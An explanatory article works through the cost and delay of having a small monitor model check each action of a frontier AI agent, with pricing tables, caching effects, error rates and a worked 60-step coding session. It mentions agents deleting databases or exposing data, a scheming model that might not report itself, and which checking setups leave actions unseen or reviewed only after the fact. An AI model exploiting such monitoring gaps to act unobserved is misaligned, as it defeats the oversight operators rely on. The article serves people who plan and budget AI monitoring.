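# What it costs in compute and time to run a small monitor on every action of a frontier model

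## What is being paid for when a second model checks the first

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies now let these models work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, running commands and editing files. No person looks closely at most of those steps, so some developers have a second model, usually smaller and cheaper, check what the first one does. The first is the main model (research papers often say "policy model"), and the second is the monitor. An action is any output of the main model that has an effect, such as a shell command, a web request, a file edit or a reply to a user. The monitor's overhead is the cost or time it adds, as a percentage of what the main model needs alone.

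Overhead matters because the developer pays to check every action, and almost all of them are harmless. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil-society groups, warns that agents are already expensive to run and that monitoring can add comparable costs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) complain in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than the risk of each deployment.

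### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in a program, called the harness, that can run tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to print a file. If it writes a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model answers the user, which Bolin notes might take hundreds of tool calls.

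The model writes the command but the harness runs it, so a monitor can check the command in between. The harness can send the monitor the proposed command, with as much of the surrounding context as the developer chooses, and run the command only if the monitor approves. Or it can run the command immediately and save a record for the monitor to read later.

Codex sends the entire conversation again with every call in the loop, so the main model's total input grows much faster than the conversation does. Suppose a session starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and gains 1,000 tokens per step. By the fiftieth call the prompt is 59,000 tokens, but the model has received 1,725,000 tokens in all. The total input to a monitor grows in the same way if it rereads the full record at every step.

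### Tokens, and why writing costs more than reading

Providers bill by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* page estimates that a token is roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, and that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. Providers charge different prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's large models, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The price table in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) shows that output tokens also cost five times as much as input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, four times as much for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and three times as much for Qwen3.8-Max.

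*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) explains why a model uses more energy to write a token than to read one. The model reads its whole prompt in one parallel pass, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to load the model's weights and the stored context from memory again, so it spends most of its time moving data. In the paper's measurements, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 3.54 seconds to read about 112,000 tokens on a single GPU. One written token used 750 to 850 times as much energy as one read token.

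That gap is far larger than any in a price list, and it can't be treated as a price ratio because Ruf and Detyniecki served one request at a time. Commercial servers generate text for many users in the same step and fetch the weights from memory once for all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes this saving in its background on inference costs.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, which mostly helps a monitor because it may read a thousand tokens and write a single word. A monitor that reasons before it answers loses some of this advantage. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, 300 tokens of reasoning cost more than 1,000 tokens of reading.

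### Prompt caching

While a model reads, it computes a set of numbers for every token in every attention layer, and it uses them again for each later token. A provider can keep these numbers for a few minutes and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it suits agents because each prompt in the loop is the previous one with something added at the end. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most of its models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5, so storing text saves money even if it is reused only once. Caching also shortens the wait. In 2024 Anthropic reported that caching a 100,000-token prompt cut the time to the first token of the answer from 11.5 seconds to 2.4.

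The match has to be exact from the first token onward. If the harness changes the list of tools halfway through a session, everything after the change counts as new text. Bolin mentions an early bug in Codex that listed the tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. When the cache works, computation grows in proportion to the length of the session rather than with its square.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, analyzed the bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that writing to and reading from the cache made up about 80% of the cost. They also tested tools that shorten the output of commands before the model reads it. The most aggressive setup removed 38.4% of the tokens in that output, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Compression can make an agent search again or take extra turns, and each extra turn sends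 the whole context again.

A token count is a poor guide to cost unless it is broken down by type. On Opus 5.5, an output token costs a hundred times as much as a token read from the cache. A monitor that is a different model cannot use the main model's cache, because the stored numbers work only for the model that computed them. It has to read the record at its full input price the first time, while the main model rereads the same text at a twentieth or a tenth of its own input price. The monitor can build its own cache if successive checks begin with the same text.

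### Price as a stand-in for compute

A monitor uses compute, meaning time on expensive chips. Outsiders rarely see how much compute it uses, so they work with prices, which are a usable substitute with some known faults.

One is the seller's margin. By the sums in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, against 12 cents a year before. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, which relies on documents that The Information obtained. A company that runs a monitor over its own model pays the cost of the chips and not the list price. (If it is short of chips, as Anthropic tells investors it has been, every hour of monitoring is also an hour it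 cannot sell, and then the list price is less misleading than it looks.)

The useful number for comparing two models is the monitor's price per token divided by the main model's. If both models had the same percentage margin, it would cancel out of this ratio. But the margin figures cover each company as a whole, and outsiders can't tell whether the monitor's margin is the same as the main model's.

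A model's size can't be inferred from its price, either. Where the size is public, price follows it only loosely. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) cites 2024 prices of 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 90 cents for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is nearly nine times the size but four and a half times the price. The sizes of frontier models are trade secrets. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), an Anthropic comparison of monitors that use little compute, omits the design of its largest model "for commercial reasons" and gives illustrative costs instead.

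A model's true cost per token depends on how busy the chips are. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, on the same pair of GPUs at different loads. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. A team that rents its own GPUs for a monitor and uses them only occasionally could therefore pay many times the listed price per token.

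### Who waits, and what can still be prevented

In blocking review, each action waits for the monitor's approval, which lets the developer stop a harmful command before it runs. The agent is idle during each check, so if a check takes two seconds and a session has 150 checked actions, the user waits five minutes longer.

In after-the-fact review, also called asynchronous or offline review, the action runs at once and the monitor reads the record later, so nobody waits for the check. If the agent deletes a database, the review comes too late to stop it, and people can only halt the agent before its next step, withdraw its access and repair the damage. Faster review can still limit the harm. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A review running ten minutes behind the agent could at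 best have shortened that exposure, not prevented it.

Checking actions after they take effect can also cost less, though the saving is smaller than one might expect because the monitor reads the same text either way. Anthropic takes 50% off input and output tokens for requests that customers submit in bulk and collect later. Checking beforehand doesn't always add a delay. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small monitor can read the user's prompt while the main model is reading it, and finish soon enough not to delay the first word of the answer. This doesn't work for a shell command, which the monitor can't judge until the main model has written it.

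### Two kinds of error

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags or blocks. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 8 of the 10, so its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so its false alarm rate is only about 1%, but 100 of its 108 flags are false alarms.

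The extra work created by the other hundred depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the action, the main model has to find another way, which takes extra steps. If it goes to a person, someone has to read it, and Srikumar and Nguyen expect the same overload that security analysts already face from thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Companies selling to the public need false-positive rates well below 1%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries among the drawbacks of the company's first classifiers for dangerous chat requests.

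A developer can usually trade false alarms for missed harmful actions, or the reverse, by changing the score at which the monitor raises a flag, so either error rate means little without the other. False alarms are easier to measure because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the number of flags is roughly the number of false alarms. Misses are harder to count because they raise no flag. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic estimate their misses in after-the-fact review by constructing transcripts that contain harmful actions and checking whether the monitor flags them. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that these synthetic attacks resemble what a real agent would do.

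### What decides the overhead

The cost and time that a monitor adds depend mainly on four things: the share of actions it checks, the number of tokens it reads per check, the ratio of its price per token to the main model's, and whether each action waits for the check. The first two largely determine the token ratio, which is the monitor's tokens, read and written, divided by the main model's. Multiplying the token ratio by the price ratio gives a first estimate of the added cost. Whether actions wait determines the added time.

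A developer can save money by checking fewer actions or by showing the monitor less of each one, but both leave more unseen. Using a monitor that is cheaper relative to the model it checks avoids this problem, which is why developers usually choose a small one. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that needed roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the compute of their largest model. Toward the bottom of that range, a developer can afford to check every action.

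A probe is even smaller. It is a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) instead of the text itself. The main model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

However, running a probe requires access to the main model's internals, while a small monitor that reads text needs only the record of what the agent did. Even a safety team with little compute of its own can run such a monitor on every action.

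## The bill for one coding session, worked through

A monitor's bill depends mostly on how much text it reads at each check. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for it. They compare monitors that look for misuse of AI agents, but the formula fits any monitor that is itself a language model. For one session:

cost = input price × (tokens read, summed over all checks) + output price × samples × (tokens written, summed over all checks)

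"Samples" is the number of times the monitor answers the same question. Pramod and colleagues averaged the scores from five answers for models on their own hardware, but used one answer for models they rented through an outside provider. The formula multiplies only the writing by this number, because a server can read a prompt once and write several answers to it. A provider that returns one answer per request charges for reading the prompt each time.

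The formula counts the part of the session that the monitor processes, but it leaves out caching and the monitor's instructions on what to look for. Both greatly affect the bill, so the example below includes them.

### Why rereading adds up

If a monitor is given only the newest message at each check, it reads each message once. Over a whole session, it reads at most the length of the session, plus its instructions once per check. If the session gets twice as long, the monitor reads twice as much.

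Now suppose that it gets the whole record at every check. If the first check takes S tokens, the record gains g tokens per step and there are n checks, the monitor reads this many tokens in total:

n × S + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of checks. At 2,000 new tokens per step, it reaches 90,000 tokens after 10 checks, 870,000 after 30 and 3.54 million after 60.

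Pramod and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller in practice than in this worst case, because the frequency of checks and the length of messages matter more. One of their monitors rereads the conversation after every message, including those from the user and the tools. Another rereads the same text only after the agent's messages, which halves the number of readings if each agent message gets one tool result in reply.

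### The main model's own bill

The example session has 60 steps and starts from a 10,000-token prompt. At each step, the main model writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results. The main model's token prices are those of Opus 5.5 ($4 per million for input, $20 per million for output), except that cached reading costs the usual tenth of the input price. Opus 5.5's actual discount for cached reading is larger, and a later part of this section repeats the calculation with it.

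The first call sends 10,000 tokens and each later call sends 2,000 more than the one before, so the sixtieth sends 128,000. Together the 60 calls send 4,140,000 tokens. Only 128,000 of these are new, and the rest come from the cache.

| Main model | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 128,000 | $4.00 | $0.512 |
| Cached input | 4,012,000 | $0.40 | $1.605 |
| Output | 30,000 | $20.00 | $0.600 |
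| Total | | | $2.717 |

This assumes that caching resumes at each call exactly where it stopped in the previous one. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes an automatic setting that does this by moving the end of the cached text forward as the conversation grows.

New and cached input make up 78% of the bill, close to the 80% or so that Weinberger and Hozez found for Claude Code. Cached reading alone makes up 59%, which may be too high. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), halving the price of cached reading on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company's mid-priced model, made the model about 20% cheaper on most agentic work. This implies that cached reading was about 40% of a typical bill before the cut. A session of 30 steps would come closer to that, at 44%.

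Anthropic also publishes a sample bill for an hour of coding with Opus 5.5, which is quite different. It has 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, so with caching most of the cost is output. The agent in this section's example passes 50,000 input tokens on its fourth call. Both bills are illustrations, and the Claude Code measurements are a better guide to where an agent's costs come from.

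### Four monitors at a quarter of the price

The monitor costs $1 per million input tokens, $5 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million cached tokens. Its instructions take 1,500 tokens. It checks all 60 actions and answers each time with a single word, which costs too little to include in the totals.

A monitor that sees only the action reads 2,000 tokens per check, 1,500 of instructions and 500 of action. Sixty checks take 120,000 tokens and cost $0.12, which is 4.4% of the main model's bill. Rereading the instructions accounts for three quarters of the monitor's cost. Pramod and colleagues used a prompt of under 100 words for this kind of monitor. Instructions of 150 tokens would cut the overhead to 1.4%, but a company's detailed policy on what its agents may do won't fit in 150 tokens.

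Caching the instructions would save about as much, if the provider allows it. Providers don't cache prompts below a minimum length, which varies by model. A tutorial from Noqta lists 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and 4,096 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A 2,000-token prompt is too short to cache on Haiku 4.5, and the provider would charge the full price without any warning.

If the monitor reads the whole record at every check, without caching, the first check takes 12,000 tokens for the instructions, the opening prompt and the first action. Each later check takes 2,000 more than the one before. By the formula above, the total is 60 × 12,000 + 2,000 × 1,770, or 4,260,000 tokens, which costs $4.26. That is an overhead of 157%, so the small model costs more than the large one it is checking. The monitor's list price is a quarter of the main model's and it reads only 3% more input, but all of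 its input costs $1.00 per million tokens, while nearly all of the main model's input costs $0.40 per million.

With caching, the monitor reads 130,000 tokens at the full price, for $0.130, and 4,130,000 at the cached price, for $0.413. The total is $0.543, an overhead of 20%. To get this saving, the developer has to put the instructions before the record, so that each prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last. In the whole-record prompts that Pramod and colleagues print, the question comes after the conversation. If all 1,500 tokens of instructions also came after it, the monitor would read them at the full price every time, and the overhead would be 23%.

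The last version also writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. That makes 18,000 output tokens, which cost $0.09 and bring the total to $0.633, or 23%.

| Monitor | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 120,000 | – | $0.12 | 4% |
| Whole record, no caching | 4,260,000 | – | $4.26 | 157% |
| Whole record, cached | 4,260,000 | – | $0.54 | 20% |
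| Whole record, cached, with reasoning | 4,260,000 | 18,000 | $0.63 | 23% |

Three hundred tokens is a modest amount of reasoning. Pramod and colleagues allowed their simplest monitors 200 tokens for two or three sentences and a score. They also ran a two-part design in which one call picks out suspicious quotes from the record and another call, repeated five times, rates them. Their limits would allow up to 2,900 written tokens per check, which would add $0.87 to the cost of this session, or 32% of the main model's bill.

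With four prompts that normally return only a number, asking for step-by-step reasoning first made the monitor write 38 to 113 times as many tokens on Qwen3.6. The multiple is so large partly because a bare number is so short. The reasoning didn't reliably improve detection.

### Longer and shorter sessions

The percentages depend on the length of the session, because the main model rereads its own record too.

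| Steps | Main model | Action alone | Whole record, no caching | Whole record, cached | Cached, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1.01 | 6% | 121% | 18% | 23% |
| 60 | $2.72 | 4% | 157% | 20% | 23% |
| 120 | $8.28 | 3% | 190% | 22% | 24% |

Caching lets the provider skip most of the computation on stored text, which makes rereading cheaper. But the provider still charges the reduced price for that text on every call, so the main model's bill grows faster than the number of steps. Going from 60 steps to 120 triples that bill but only doubles the action-only monitor's, so the monitor's relative overhead falls.

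The cost of a monitor that rereads the whole record from its own cache grows along with the main model's cost. In a very long session, rereading makes up nearly all of both costs, so the overhead approaches 25%, the ratio of the monitor's price to the main model's. If the monitor doesn't use caching, the overhead approaches 250%. A monitor that read the finished 60-step record only once, at the end, would cost about $0.13.

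### The same session at current prices

Anthropic charges a twentieth of the input price for cached reads on both Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges a tenth on most of its models since GPT-5.6 and a twentieth on four of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

If cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal input price, the main model's bill for the 60 steps falls from $2.72 to $1.91. If the monitor gets the same discount, the overheads become 6% for the action alone, 223% for the whole record without caching, 18% with caching and 22% with reasoning. A deeper discount raises the percentage overhead of a monitor without a cache because it cuts only the main model's bill.

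The monitor may well not get the same discount on cached input. Haiku 4.5 costs a quarter as much as Opus 5.5 for new input and for output, but its cached input costs a tenth of its normal input price, or $0.10 per million tokens, which is half of Opus 5.5's $0.20. On the token counts above, the cached monitor's overhead would be 28%, or 33% with reasoning. Haiku 4.5 also uses an older tokenizer, and Anthropic says the newer one produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. Allowing for that lowers the two figures to about 22% and 27%.

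In November, Anthropic cut the price of its most capable general model, which created another pair where one model costs a quarter as much as the other. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, though its cached reads again cost half as much as the larger model's. A Sonnet 5.5 monitor on a Fable 5.2 agent would add 22% to the session's bill with caching and 28% with reasoning.

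At these prices, a quarter-price monitor that rereads the record from cache adds between 18% and 33% to the session's bill, depending on the pair of models and whether the monitor reasons.

### Charges that the example leaves out

The sums above leave out the premium for storing text in the cache, which is a quarter of the input price at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The premium applies to both the main model and the monitor, so it has little effect on the overheads. At the Opus 5.5 discount, it changes those of the action-only monitor and the two cached monitors by less than one percentage point.

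A cache can also expire in the middle of a session. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns that the five-minute lifetime counts from the start of the request, so a slow test suite can outlast it. In the original example, one expiry halfway through would add about 25 cents to the main model's bill and 6 cents to the monitor's, and the overhead would stay near 20%. A monitor that checks rarely is more likely to lose its cache between checks. If steps take 12 seconds and the monitor looks at one action in thirty, six minutes pass between checks and the cache expires every time. OpenAI's default lifetime of 30 minutes would be long enough.

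False alarms matter more. Each extra step that the main model takes after a wrongly blocked action adds about 7 cents, or 2.5%, to its bill. Two wrongly blocked actions in a session would therefore cost more than running the action-only monitor on all 60 steps. A 1% false alarm rate would add an average of 0.6 steps per session, increasing the main model's bill by about 1.5%. Because these costs appear on the main model's bill, a developer who looks only at the monitor's bill will underestimate the overhead.

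### Waiting time

When each action waits for approval, the slowdown is:

slowdown = share of actions checked × seconds per check ÷ seconds per step

Suppose each step takes 12 seconds for the main model to write and the command to run, and each check adds one second. If the monitor checks every action, a 12-minute session takes 13 minutes, or about 8% longer. If it checks a third of the actions, the session takes 20 seconds longer, or about 3%.

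How much the monitor slows the agent depends on the main model's speed, not the monitor's price, because the same check is a larger share of a shorter step. Franzen reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than the previous version, and that a fast mode can raise the speed up to 2.5 times at double the token price. Customers who pay for fast mode would therefore notice the monitor more. If a faster main model cut the step from 12 seconds to 8, for example, the one-second check would slow the agent by 12.5%.

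One second is also optimistic for a monitor that reads the whole record. In this session, the record reaches 100,000 tokens at the 45th check. At the speeds Anthropic reported in 2024 for a prompt of that length, a late check would add 20% to the time its step takes with caching and 96% without. Newer and smaller models may well be faster.

### Which inputs matter most

If the monitor reads the whole record, caching has the largest effect on its cost. Without a cache, the bill is almost eight times as high. Showing the monitor only recent steps can cost more than having it reread everything from cache. If it sees the last five steps, about 10,000 tokens, along with the action and the instructions, each check takes 12,000 tokens. Monitoring the session then costs $0.72, or 27%, compared with 20% for rereading everything from cache. As the five-step window moves forward, the text after the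 instructions begins differently each time, so it no longer matches the cached version.

The added cost is proportional to the monitor's price. A monitor at a tenth of the main model's price, with the same caching discount, would add 8% to the bill instead of 20%. Even at that price, rereading the record without a cache would add 63%.

If the monitor that reads the whole record checks only every third action, its overhead falls from 20% to about 10%. It still has to read all the new text at full price eventually, so only the rereading shrinks. The action-only monitor costs a third as much when it makes a third of the checks.

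Waiting time falls in proportion to the share of actions checked, and reasoning affects it far more than it affects the bill. If the monitor writes 100 tokens per second, 300 tokens of reasoning lengthen a one-second check to four seconds and raise the slowdown from 8% to 33%. Over the 60 steps, the reasoning adds nine cents to the bill and three minutes to the session.

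## How much cheaper the small model really is

The worked example's quarter-price monitor corresponds to a middle-sized model. The smallest models now cost far less. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, and its last two columns divide each model's price by that of the same company's flagship.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Price ratio, new input | Price ratio, cached input |
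|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.25% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 6.25% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 25% | 25% |
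| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 15.00 | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.50 | 7.5% | 15% |

The Claude prices are those Anthropic listed in November 2026. The Astra and Sol prices come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* page, and the Luna price comes from an earlier edition. Carbon's price, which applies from December 1, comes from Faisal (2026), *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, and Neon's comes from Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*. Flash-Lite's price is the one Google listed in October. Google has since launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen for quick, low-cost tasks, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026), so Google's ratio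 may have changed.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the smallest model costs an eightieth as much per new token as the flagship. The gap is narrower for cached tokens, which make up most of what a monitor reads if it rereads the whole record. A cached token costs a fortieth of the input price on Fable 5.2 and a tenth on Haiku 5.5, so it costs a twentieth as much on Haiku as on Fable.

Haiku 5.5 also becomes five times as expensive when a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. Anthropic's larger current models have no such surcharge. In the 60-step session, a Haiku monitor that rereads the whole record would cross the limit at the 46th check. The last 15 checks would cost about 10 cents, three times as much as the first 45 together. The surcharge would raise the overhead on an Opus 5.5 agent from 3% to 7%, not counting any reasoning tokens. Cutting the record to its latest 50,000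 tokens at the 46th check would reduce the cost of the last 15 checks to about 2 cents, but the record would no longer include the start of the session. Luna's price rises only at 272,000 tokens, so a Luna monitor on GPT-6.2 Astra would add 1.4% to the cost of the same session.

A monitor that doesn't have to answer immediately can cost even less. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. At the larger discount, Luna's price per new token is 0.75% of Astra's, but the monitor's verdict may arrive hours after the action.

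### The same monitor on a dearer or cheaper model

The same monitor adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. A 2025 forum post used this to estimate the cost of Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous chat requests. The classifiers had added about 20% to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4's price per token was five times as high, so classifiers of the same size would add about 4%. The post acknowledged that Opus 4 might cost only twice as much as Sonnet to run, despite the larger difference in price, in which case they would add about 10%.

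By the same arithmetic, the monitor's relative cost rises when the main model gets cheaper. Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens. By April 2026 a later version, Opus 4.6, cost $5, according to Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026), and Opus 5.5 now costs $4. If the classifiers still cost what they did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the number of tokens stayed the same, they would add 12% to the cost of Opus 4.6 and 15% to that of Opus 5.5.

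When the main model gets cheaper, a monitor's relative cost can rise more than headline prices suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for new input and for output, which alone would raise a monitor's cost relative to the main model's by a quarter. But OpenAI also cut the price of cached input by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. Together the cuts lower the main model's bill for the 60-step session from $6.79 to $3.83. A GPT-6.2 Sol monitor that rereads the record from its cache would add 10% to the first bill and 18% to the second.

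OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims that the new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If the saved tokens are private reasoning that the monitor never reads, the main model's bill falls further and the monitor's stays the same. If they are text in the record, the monitor's bill falls too, but each saved token lowers it only by the monitor's input price, while the main model's bill falls by its output price.

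Fable 5.2's fast mode doubles token prices, so a monitor running at normal speed adds half its usual percentage to the customer's bill.

### When a cheap token doesn't mean a cheap check

The cost of running a model depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviewed Haiku 5.5 on the day of its release, found that users can't turn its reasoning off and can only adjust how much effort it uses. He asked for the same drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, at different settings. The lowest setting took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, while the highest took more than five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much at the same price per token.

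A monitor's output can easily cost more than its input. The low-effort drawing used nearly 1,900 output tokens, which is more than a verdict takes. If each check in the 60-step session used that many, a monitor given only the action would add 3.6% to an Opus 5.5 agent's bill instead of 0.6%. Flash-Lite is less suited to this kind of monitor because its output, including reasoning, costs more than eight times as much per token as its input, compared with five times for the other models in the table.

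Lowering the effort setting also lowers performance. Webmasto's *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi* (2026), a Turkish report on the launch, lists Anthropic's score of 39.2% for Haiku 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Citing VentureBeat, it adds that the model got this score at the highest effort and scores around 20% at the default setting. Terminal-Bench doesn't test monitoring, but a developer who chooses Haiku for its published scores and budgets for short answers may be budgeting for weaker performance than those scores show.

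A tokenizer that splits text into more pieces also raises the bill at the same price per token. Willison found that a long prompt took about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on Haiku 4.5. At that ratio, a 90% cut in the price per token lowers the price of the same text by 87.5%, and text that was 80,000 tokens on the old model reaches the 100,000-token limit on the new one. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, Anthropic puts the average saving at around 75%, including the effect of the new tokenizer. The price per token also fell by only 50% for prompts over 100,000 tokens, though these made up only about a tenth of requests to Haiku 4.5.

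Webmasto reports that Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 use the same tokenizer, so their per-token prices can be compared directly. When the models come from different companies, as when Luna checks a Claude agent, the developer has to run the same text through both tokenizers before comparing prices.

### Older models are often dearer

An older model may not be cheaper to use as a monitor. In an online discussion of OpenAI's internal monitoring, one commenter worried that a new model that had started scheming might not report itself, which would be a reason to use an older one. Another participant wrote that GPT-5 and its successors were among the cheapest models per token that OpenAI had ever made, that GPT-4 was certainly more expensive, and that perhaps only GPT-3.5 would save money. The "mini" versions of current models are cheap, but OpenAI distills them from the larger models, training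 them to imitate those models, and a commenter pointed out that they might pick up the same misalignment.

Current price lists mostly support the point about cost. Anthropic still charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, nearly twice the price of Fable 5.2 and 150 times that of Haiku 5.5. Haiku 4.5 costs ten times as much as Haiku 5.5 for prompts under the limit. Some of the difference may be because few people still use the old models. Chips serving a model with little traffic sit idle much of the time, and Patil measured how much that can raise the cost per token.

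Google's smallest models are an exception. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output, less than the newer 3.5 version. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists the still older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 and $0.40, a third of the 3.5 version's input price and less than a sixth of its output price. A developer can use an older model as a cheaper monitor if such a weak model is good enough at the job.

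### List price and serving cost

Google's recent price changes show that the price ratio between two models can change a lot while the models stay the same. Carbon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens until the end of November, and it rose to $4 on December 1. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model that could serve as a monitor, costs $0.75 until the end of December and $1.50 from January 1, 2027. Flash's price was therefore 37.5% of Carbon's in November, is 19% in December and will be 37.5% again in January, even though the compute per token may not have changed.

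Neon, the smaller model, went on sale on November 18 at $3, when Carbon still cost $2. For the rest of the month, a Neon monitor would have cost one and a half times as much per token as the Carbon agent it was checking. Even now, Neon's list price is only 25% below Carbon's, though Google says Neon is 60% cheaper and three times as fast, according to Mint. Jagran Josh cites independent tests at default settings that found a saving of about 32% per task. These figures can all be correct, because cost per task also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

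OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a similar case. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum, reports that Luna's input price fell from $1.00 to $0.20 in the summer of 2026. OpenAI may have found ways to serve the model more cheaply, accepted a lower margin, or both, but customers saw only the new price.

Differences in profit margin alone could make the cost ratio very different from the price ratio. Suppose a company keeps 80% of the revenue from its flagship and 20% of the revenue from its smallest model, after the cost of serving each. If the small model's price were an 80th of the flagship's, it would cost a 20th as much to serve. With the margins reversed, it would cost a 320th as much. These margins are invented, but outsiders can't rule out either case without knowing the margin on each model. They would also need to know how large the models are,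 which chips they run on and how busy those chips are. The forum estimate gives a range of 4% to 10% because of this uncertainty, with the lower figure based on price and the higher one on a guess at the cost.

These considerations matter to a company that monitors its own agents, and to outsiders trying to judge whether it could afford to monitor more of them. A customer who buys both models can ignore them, because the customer's cost is the list price.

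### Whether the gap is widening

Anthropic's prices haven't followed a steady trend over the past few years. The table shows input prices per million tokens, and the older ones come from an earlier Anthropic price list.

| Period | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Smallest ÷ largest | Middle ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Haiku 3, $0.25 | Sonnet 3.5, $3 | Opus 3, $15 | 1.7% | 20% |
| Mid-2025 | Haiku 3.5, $0.80 | Sonnet 4, $3 | Opus 4, $15 | 5.3% | 20% |
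| April 2026 | Haiku 4.5, $1 | Sonnet 4.6, $3 | Opus 4.6, $5 | 20% | 60% |
| November 2026 | Haiku 5.5, $0.10 | Sonnet 5.5, $2 | Fable 5.2, $8 | 1.25% | 25% |

The price gap between Haiku and Opus narrowed for two years, because each new Haiku cost more than the last and Opus became cheaper, but it widened again within months. Someone budgeting for a monitor in April 2026 would have concluded that the smallest model cost 20% as much as the largest. The smallest model now costs 2.5% as much as Opus 5.5, the current Opus model.

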